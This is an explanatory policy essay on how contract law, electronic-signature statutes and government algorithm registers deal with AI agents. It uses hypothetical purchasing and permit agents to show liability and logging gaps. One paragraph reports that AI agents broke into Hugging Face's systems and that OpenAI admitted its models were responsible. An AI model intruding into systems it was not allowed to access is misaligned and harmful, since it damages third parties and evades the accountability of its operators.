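The governor signed the Utah Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995. Under the act, a business that wanted to sign documents electronically would go to a certification authority, a state-licensed company that would check the business's identity and issue a certificate linking the business to a public key. Anyone who received a signed document could look up the certificate in an online database and check the signature. The act treated signatures made this way as valid, which gave businesses legal certainty.

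Biddle (1996), in *Misplaced Priorities*, criticised how the act divided losses. A certification authority could cap its liability at an amount stated in the certificate. A user who carelessly let a thief get the private key could be liable, without any cap, for everything the thief signed. If the thief had taken a credit card instead, the user would generally have risked no more than $50, so an ordinary customer had little reason to want a certificate.

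Utah gave up on the scheme gradually. At first, a state agency had to act as a certification authority. The Utah Legislature (2000) made this optional by changing "shall" to "may". It also enacted its own version of UETA that year, according to the later repeal bill. The governor signed the repeal bill on 10 March 2006, and it took effect on 1 May, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*. The repeal suggests that few businesses depended on the act.

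One reason may be that the certainty was worth little. Troutman Pepper reports that courts rarely refuse to enforce an electronic contract unless something else casts doubt on it. If a password and a delivery receipt will satisfy a judge, most companies won't also pay for a certificate, particularly if their customers would need one too.

Laws that let people use any method spread much further. By 2024, more than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* puts the total at over 100 jurisdictions. These figures don't measure how much people used electronic signatures, and a law that requires nothing of businesses is easier to pass. Digital signatures have also become widely used since Utah's scheme, because HTTPS relies on them. Utah's experience is therefore evidence against a licensing scheme that gives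 users little benefit and a large risk, rather than against digital signatures.

A law on agent IDs could repeat Utah's mistake if it presumed that any order signed with BUY-03's key came from the manufacturer. If a thief stole the key, the manufacturer would have to prove that it had not sent the thief's orders. To avoid that risk, a small company might reasonably prefer that its agent not sign orders. Under section 9 of UETA, by contrast, the signature would be only one piece of evidence about who sent an order.

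### Europe's graded signatures

The European Union tried to combine the two approaches. Its 1999 directive gave the most secure electronic signatures the same legal effect as handwritten ones, and stopped courts from rejecting less secure ones just because they were electronic. In 2006, the European Commission reported that people were using the most secure kind much less than it had expected. Banks and other companies preferred to build systems for their own customers, and different suppliers' products often did not work together.

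The directive's replacement, a regulation called eIDAS, has applied to electronic signatures since July 2016. It keeps the idea of grades:

| Grade | What it requires | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Any electronic mark that a person uses to sign, such as a typed name | Courts cannot reject it just because it is electronic |
| Advanced | A link to one signer, who controls the means of signing, and a way to detect later changes | The same, though it is usually stronger evidence |
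| Qualified | An advanced signature made with a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider | Equivalent to a handwritten signature throughout the EU |

The EU also divides losses differently from Utah. If a supervised provider of qualified certificates breaches its duties and someone suffers a loss, the law presumes the provider was at fault unless the provider proves otherwise. A provider can still limit its liability by telling customers in advance about restrictions on how they may use its service.

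Under eIDAS, only people can sign, so companies and other organisations use electronic seals instead. The manufacturer could let its purchasing system seal every order automatically. With a qualified seal, the highest grade in eIDAS, a court would presume that the order came from the manufacturer and that nobody had altered it. But Brandt's own orders could carry the same seal as BUY-03's, so even a qualified seal need not show whether a person or an agent placed the order.

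Grades could still be useful for agents. A law could require a signed agent ID with a spending limit for large orders only.

### The case that labels are unnecessary

If the law already binds the principal, a label may seem to add only paperwork. The seller of the valves can sue the manufacturer whether Brandt, a clerk or BUY-03 placed the order. The manufacturer knows it will have to pay for BUY-03's mistakes, so it has good reason to test the agent, limit its spending and keep records. It also knows better than a legislature which records are worth their cost.

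The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that providers of shopping agents already manage their risks through contract terms, features that prevent errors, and logs of what the agent did. Stanford Law School's project *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* starts from the hypothesis that UETA, E-SIGN and similar laws can easily handle many of the important problems agents raise.

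A badly designed labelling law could make contracts less reliable. Suppose a statute made unlabelled orders void, and the price of valves fell from $4 to $3 after BUY-03 ordered 10,000. If the manufacturer had left off the label, it could cancel the order, buy the same valves elsewhere and save $10,000. The penalty for a missing label should therefore be something like a fine, which wouldn't let the company that omitted the label escape the contract.

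I find this argument convincing for ordinary contracts between businesses that know each other. The seller has the manufacturer's name, address and payment details, and probably a record of earlier orders. UETA applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and strangers who harm each other have made no such agreement.

### When the victim cannot find the principal

Hugging Face had no contract with the agents that broke into its systems, and for about a week it did not know whose they were. A rule that the principal must pay does not help a victim who does not know whom to sue. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. By then, OpenAI had publicly admitted that its models were responsible, and an operator that kept quiet might never have faced such a case.

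The chance of escaping liability also weakens the principal's incentive to be careful. The principal can expect to pay the loss an agent causes multiplied by the probability that the victim finds the principal and proves the claim. If the loss is $40,000 and victims succeed one time in four, the expected payment is $10,000. The principal would then lose money by spending $20,000 on a safeguard, even one certain to prevent the loss.

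Good records can raise the expected bill for the company that keeps them. If detailed logs and a visible agent ID raised the victim's chance of success to three in four, the bill would rise to $30,000. Liability alone therefore encourages a company to keep records that help it, such as proof that Brandt asked for only 1,000 valves, but discourages records that mainly help the people its agents harm. Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence, but they have much less power over one that never created a record, unless a law required it to. This is the best reason I can see for a legal duty to label agents' actions.

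Human agents have a reason to identify their principals that software lacks. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a human agent who conceals the principal's identity becomes a party to the contract and may have to perform it. Disclosure avoids this liability and lets the other party judge whether the principal can pay. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that the law cannot punish software in the same way. They call the result the "disclosure problem" and want developers to train shopping agents to disclose their principals. A legal duty on the agent's user or provider would be more dependable, because training can fail and a dishonest user can choose a different model.

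Riedl and Desai also note that a human agent who spends $150 when the principal allowed only $100 may be liable for the extra $50. BUY-03 has no money, so the manufacturer, the seller or the agent's provider must bear the whole cost of its mistake.

### Proving what the software did

Even when the two companies know each other, they may disagree about what happened. The manufacturer's log might show an order for 1,000 valves and the seller's an order for 10,000. Section 9 lets the seller use any evidence, but the most useful evidence may be inside the manufacturer's systems.

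Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman think such disputes will be common. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which summarises an interview with them, lists main problems that include the difficulty of proving what an agent agreed to and the risk that one error could be repeated across millions of transactions and lead to class actions. They also discuss ratification, under which a company can become bound by a deal its agent had no authority to make if it later accepts the deal. The manufacturer might ratify the order by installing 3,000 of the valves before anyone checked the invoice.

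Retailers have a similar problem with consumers. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns that the limits of an agent's authority can be hard to prove after a purchase, and that the retailer may bear the cost while the purchase is disputed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that sellers automatically check an agent's authority before the deal, so that they rely less on whether the agent appears authorized and are less likely to blame the wrong person.

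The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has proposed an open standard, the Legal Context Protocol, for recording the terms of each deal. An agent retrieves the terms before it commits to a purchase, and the payment produces a digital proof of them. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says that without a shared record, a dispute becomes "an argument about whose records to believe". The AAA earns its income from resolving disputes, so it has an interest in becoming part of this system, but the point is sound. A shared record would settle whether BUY-03 ordered 1,000 valves or 10,000, but it would not show what Brandt had asked for. The AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol does not solve model mistakes or questions of authority.

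Blycha and colleagues want to go much further. They argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly gave it authority. They would register each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that a computer checks whenever the system acts. This could help with agents that work across many organisations. For the valve order, it would add expense to identify a customer the seller already knew.

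### Whether the old laws fit AI agents

Lawyers mostly agree that UETA and E-SIGN cover AI agents, but disagree about how well. The definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to include them, but the theory behind it fits them less well. UETA's drafters held that a company's intention comes from how it programmed and used the machine, and nobody programmed BUY-03 to order 10,000 valves. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* raises the question of what the principal agreed to, and when, if the agent made most of the choices. According to Browne Jacobson's *The Impact of Agentic AI on English Contract Law*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England, noted in 2021 that truly autonomous systems raise questions about intention that older automated systems do not.

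Courts could answer most of these questions by asking what risks the company accepted when it deployed the agent. That would usually produce the same result as the tool theory. But the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* reports McCormack and Hoffman's view that leaving courts to decide case by case will be costly and unpredictable.

American law reformers do not seem to be in a hurry. The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote UETA, announced new committees in February 2026, but none of them deals with UETA or AI agents (*New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*, 2026). UNCITRAL has discussed combining its electronic commerce texts into one, which it expects would help countries enact them (UNCITRAL, 2026).

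One of the American committees will study who should bear the loss from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers, which UETA leaves to a separate body of commercial law. Its work could matter a great deal for payments by agents. Under the present rules, if a bank and a business customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss from a payment it did not authorise. In the supplier payment, the agent used J. Palmer's genuine login, so the manufacturer would probably bear the $48,000 loss unless it could recover the money from the fraudster.

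The committee could give banks and customers a reason to use labels without requiring them to. If a customer had instructed the bank not to let agents pay new account numbers, and the bank let a labelled agent do so anyway, the bank could bear the loss. If the customer had let its agent work under a clerk's login, the loss would stay with the customer.

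## Government registers of algorithms and logs of automated decisions

Contract law works fairly well without labels because a seller who receives a bad order usually knows whom to sue. Someone refused a permit or benefit by a public office also knows whom to complain about, but can't go to a competing office. They have to appeal, and it helps to know whether a person or a program made the decision, and on what evidence. Britain and the United States already publish lists of the algorithms their governments use, but these describe systems and contain almost nothing about individual decisions. The European Union has passed rules that will require some systems to log events automatically.

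### What three governments record

Britain's scheme is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that departments fill in and publish on a central website. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires one record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. The first part of each record is a short, plain description of the tool, and the second explains how it works and what effect it has.

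Whether a tool needs a record depends on how it is used. A program that turns handwriting into text doesn't need one if it digitises old documents for an archive, but it may need one if it reads application forms, because people with unusual handwriting might be refused more often. An AI assistant that civil servants use to summarise meetings doesn't need a record either. If a civil servant started using it to assess applications, it would need one, but the department might not know about the new use.

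Federal agencies in the United States list their uses of AI every year. In *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget lets them report many uses of ordinary commercial software together, because listing each one would not be feasible. An agent bundled with an office suite might therefore never get its own entry.

The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that decide who qualifies for essential public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Articles 49 and 71 add a database in which providers register their systems and public bodies register their use of them.

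| | UK standard | US inventory | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Central departments and some public bodies | Federal agencies, with an exception for the Defense Department | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them |
| What an entry describes | One tool | One use of AI; agencies can group common commercial products | One system, or one public body's use of it |
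| Who can read the entries | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, except for police, migration, asylum and border systems |
| Entries in 2026 | 125 by April | 3,611 | None required yet |
| Logs of what a system did | Not part of the standard | Not part of the inventory | Automatic logs, from December 2027 |

The EU postponed most of its duties just before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in the act's Annex III, including those used for benefits. High-risk AI built into products has until August 2028.

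Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Those sections include Articles 12 and 26 but not the duty to register, which is in section 5. That duty still probably can't have much effect before December 2027, because section 1, which defines which systems are high-risk, is delayed.

Legislators kept a registration requirement that the European Commission had wanted to drop. Under the deal described in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, providers must register a system that is on the Annex III list even if they decide it isn't risky. Without that requirement, a provider could take its system off the public list simply by giving it a favourable assessment.

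### Late and missing entries

The British government made its standard mandatory for departments in February 2024. Computer Weekly reports that the website had seven records a month later, and that only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office they always or usually complied. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, found 33 records in January 2025 and warned that slow progress was putting public trust at risk.

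Part of the delay was administrative. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes a phased rollout in which each department first had to search its own organisation for tools that needed a record. The service also rewrote the template so teams would need fewer drafts. Departments were short of people who could do this work, since about half the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

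Departments also faced few consequences for filing late. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) note that nobody outside the department reviews a record, and that a department can use a tool without filing one. They compare this with China, where private companies must register public-facing AI services before launch. Regulators there check the filings, and some app stores refuse apps that have no registration number. China's register had 5,822 entries in November 2025, but despite the strict enforcement, the public sees only a brief summary of each.

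By the end of 2025, British departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. That target did not cover tools they found later or the public bodies attached to departments, such as the Land Registry and the prison service, which deal with a great many people.

Police forces don't have to file records under the standard. DSIT, the department responsible for it, counted two police records in its *Response* to an information request. One describes a tool that helps officers in Hampshire and the Thames Valley grade the risk of further domestic abuse.

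The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most British benefits, refused a request for information about the AI tools it intended to put on the register. It claimed an exemption because it planned to publish the information later. ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, found that the department could not rely on that exemption.

The same department has used algorithms for about five years to look for benefit fraud. The committee's chair told Trendall that the case showed why departments must be open about machine learning (*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026).

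In the United States, the 2025 inventory was late partly because of a government shutdown. Agencies were supposed to submit their lists by 4 November 2025, which fell during the shutdown, and post them by 2 December, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. OMB published the combined inventory on 14 April 2026.

The US federal government's inventory of AI uses contains 3,611 entries, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Only 1,818 of them were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Asked whether the increase came from more AI or better reporting, the Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's entries rose by about 2,260% to 425, which implies it listed 18 the year before. NASA therefore accounts for 22% of the government's increase.

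The number of agencies reporting AI uses also rose, from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. But when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the earlier inventories of 23 large civilian agencies, it recommended that 15 of them add missing information and bring their data into line with the rules. Agencies still differ widely in how many of their uses they class as "high-impact", the label that triggers extra safeguards.

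### Who reads a register

Few people who receive a government decision will look up the algorithm behind it. According to the Open Government Partnership, when the British government asked members of the public about the standard, they liked the idea of published records but expected specialists to read them on their behalf. Specialists such as journalists and campaigners can do this only if the records are detailed enough.

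*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on European registers, including a study in which Dutch watchdogs and oversight bodies found the entries of limited use. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. The early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki mostly covered uncontroversial systems and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, which critics call "ethics theater".

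The Dutch study also found that filling in a register entry made officials consider whether a system was justified, what law allowed it and how they were managing its risks. German trading firms had a similar experience when regulators made them tag their algorithms. A register may therefore improve a system before anyone outside government reads the entry, but it won't help someone who has already received a bad decision.

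### A permit refused in a caseworker's queue

Suppose a café owner, M. Okafor, asks the city for a permit to put four tables on the pavement. Her application goes into the queue of a caseworker, D. Hughes. An agent, PERMIT-06, works through the queue under Hughes's login.

On 12 June 2026, the agent reads Okafor's insurance certificate, which expires on 04/09/2026, meaning 4 September. The agent takes the first number as the month and reads the date as 9 April. It refuses the application and sends a standard letter with Hughes's name at the bottom. The table assumes that the city has published a register entry and keeps an ordinary log.

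| Question | Register | Log | Decision letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Anyone | City staff, and perhaps the supplier | Okafor |
| Does the city use an agent for permits? | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Did the agent decide this case? | Not shown | Hughes appears to have decided it | Hughes appears to have decided it |
| Why did the city refuse? | A general description of the checks | Status changed to "refused: insurance" | "Your insurance has expired" |
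| Who can correct it? | A contact for the tool | Not shown | The appeals office |

Okafor can see from the letter that something is wrong, because her insurance is valid. But if she sends the certificate again, it will go back into the same queue and the agent will probably misread it again. She needs to know that software read the date so she can ask for a person to look at it. Hughes needs to know too, because the log currently records the agent's mistake as Hughes's.

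If the log recorded the agent's name, PERMIT-06, and the date it extracted, the city could also find the other applications the agent got wrong. The agent can swap the day and month when the day is 12 or lower, which is true of 144 dates a year. The swap changes 132 of these dates and leaves the other 12, such as 5 May, the same. If expiry dates are spread evenly over the year, about 36% of certificates are at risk of being misread.

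Many of those misreadings would not change the result. Some would lead to wrongful refusals like Okafor's, and others would give permits to people whose insurance had run out. For example, a certificate that expired on 9 April, written 09/04/2026, would look valid until September. Appeals would never reveal errors in applicants' favour, because people don't appeal when they get the permit they wanted.

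This agent might fall outside all three regimes. The British mandate applies to central government, although the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* page also lists records from several councils. The American inventory covers federal agencies. The EU's high-risk list includes essential benefits and residence permits but does not appear to include pavement tables. This gap is large because cities and councils make many of the everyday decisions that agents could easily take over.

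### Rights that depend on who decided

If an agent in an EU country refused someone housing benefit in 2028, that person would have more to work with. Article 26 requires the office to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives them a right to a clear explanation of the system's role if the decision seriously affects them. (Article 50's notice would apply only if they dealt with the agent directly, for instance in a chat.)

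However, if the office refused the benefit on 12 June and kept its logs for only the minimum of six months, it could delete the evidence on 12 December, before a tribunal heard the appeal in February. Article 26 also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so a court might expect the office to keep logs for longer. A clearer rule would require the office to keep the log of any refusal until the deadline for appeals had passed and any appeal had ended.

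When Britain's Public Accounts Committee asked how citizens could challenge decisions made with AI, officials pointed to a bill that has since become the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets people contest significant automated decisions and ask for a human to step in, but only if no person was meaningfully involved in the original decision. The transparency standard also covers tools that merely assist an official, so a tool can be on the public register while the people it affects have no right to a human review under the Act.

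That makes an accurate log especially important. The city could currently use its log to argue that Hughes refused the permit, so Okafor has already had a human decision. That argument would be weak if Hughes had clicked "refuse" on 60 of the agent's recommendations in five minutes, but Okafor could show this had happened only if the log separately recorded what the agent proposed, what Hughes approved and when.

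### Agents that change faster than the register

Governments are still working out how to supervise AI agents in public services. In September 2026, officials from several countries announced a new group to study the question at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) writes in *Governing with agentic AI* that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep these systems safe and trustworthy. The group is just starting and its members have different legal systems, so they probably won't have common rules for logging what agents do soon.

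Existing registers suit tools that do one job and change slowly. British departments must update a record after a "substantive" change, such as moving a tool from trial to full use, but they decide what is substantive. If PERMIT-06's supplier replaced the underlying model in May and the new one read dates differently, the register entry might stay the same. The American inventory comes out once a year, so it could be wrong for months. Chinese companies must report changes to their filings within ten working days.

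The Stop Rogue AI Act would require federal agencies to keep continuous inventories, which would stay more current. But even with such an inventory, a city official would need the log to find the applications that PERMIT-06 had refused.

### Whether governments should face a stricter duty

Governments have stronger reasons than businesses to label what their AI agents do. Governments can take away a person's income or home, and the law often requires them to explain their decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments, with a chance to confront the witnesses against them. If an agent prepared the case but the file names a caseworker who never read it, the recipient will question someone who can't explain the evidence.

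Unlike a company with a sales bot, a permit office can't lose customers by disclosing that it uses an AI agent. Many countries also give the public a right to see government records. That right is less useful if the records credit an agent's work to an employee.

Security is a better reason to limit what registers publish. If a benefits office published every sign of fraud that its software checked for, fraudsters would avoid them. The British policy sensibly uses the exemptions in freedom of information law. Under the policy, departments should usually publish a less detailed record in sensitive cases, and omit the record only when even the tool's existence must stay secret.

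The EU puts all registered police, migration, asylum and border systems in a non-public section of its register. That seems too broad, given that the American public inventory lists 256 uses that support law enforcement at the Justice and Homeland Security departments alone. A published entry can be vague, but it still shows that a system exists.

Security is also less of a concern for individual letters. Telling someone that software helped to refuse their claim reveals very little about how to deceive it. An office investigating a suspected fraudster could delay the notice until it has decided the case.

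Cost is a reasonable objection to long register entries, especially for small councils. Labelling logs and letters should be cheaper, because case-handling software can add an agent's name to both automatically once the agent has its own account.

The risk that officials will blame the machine is harder to avoid. A letter that says only "this decision was made by AI" gives an office an excuse and leaves the applicant with nobody to argue with. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes from their use*, calls for enforceable accountability for AI that agencies run themselves or buy from vendors. Britain's standard already requires a senior official to answer for each record, but that person may have little to do with any particular case.

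The letter could instead name both the agent and a person who can change its decision. Okafor's letter might say, "An AI agent checked your application and found that your insurance expired on 9 April 2026. D. Hughes is responsible for this decision and can correct it." She would see at once that the date was wrong and know whom to call. The city would also have to give Hughes the time and authority to reopen the case.
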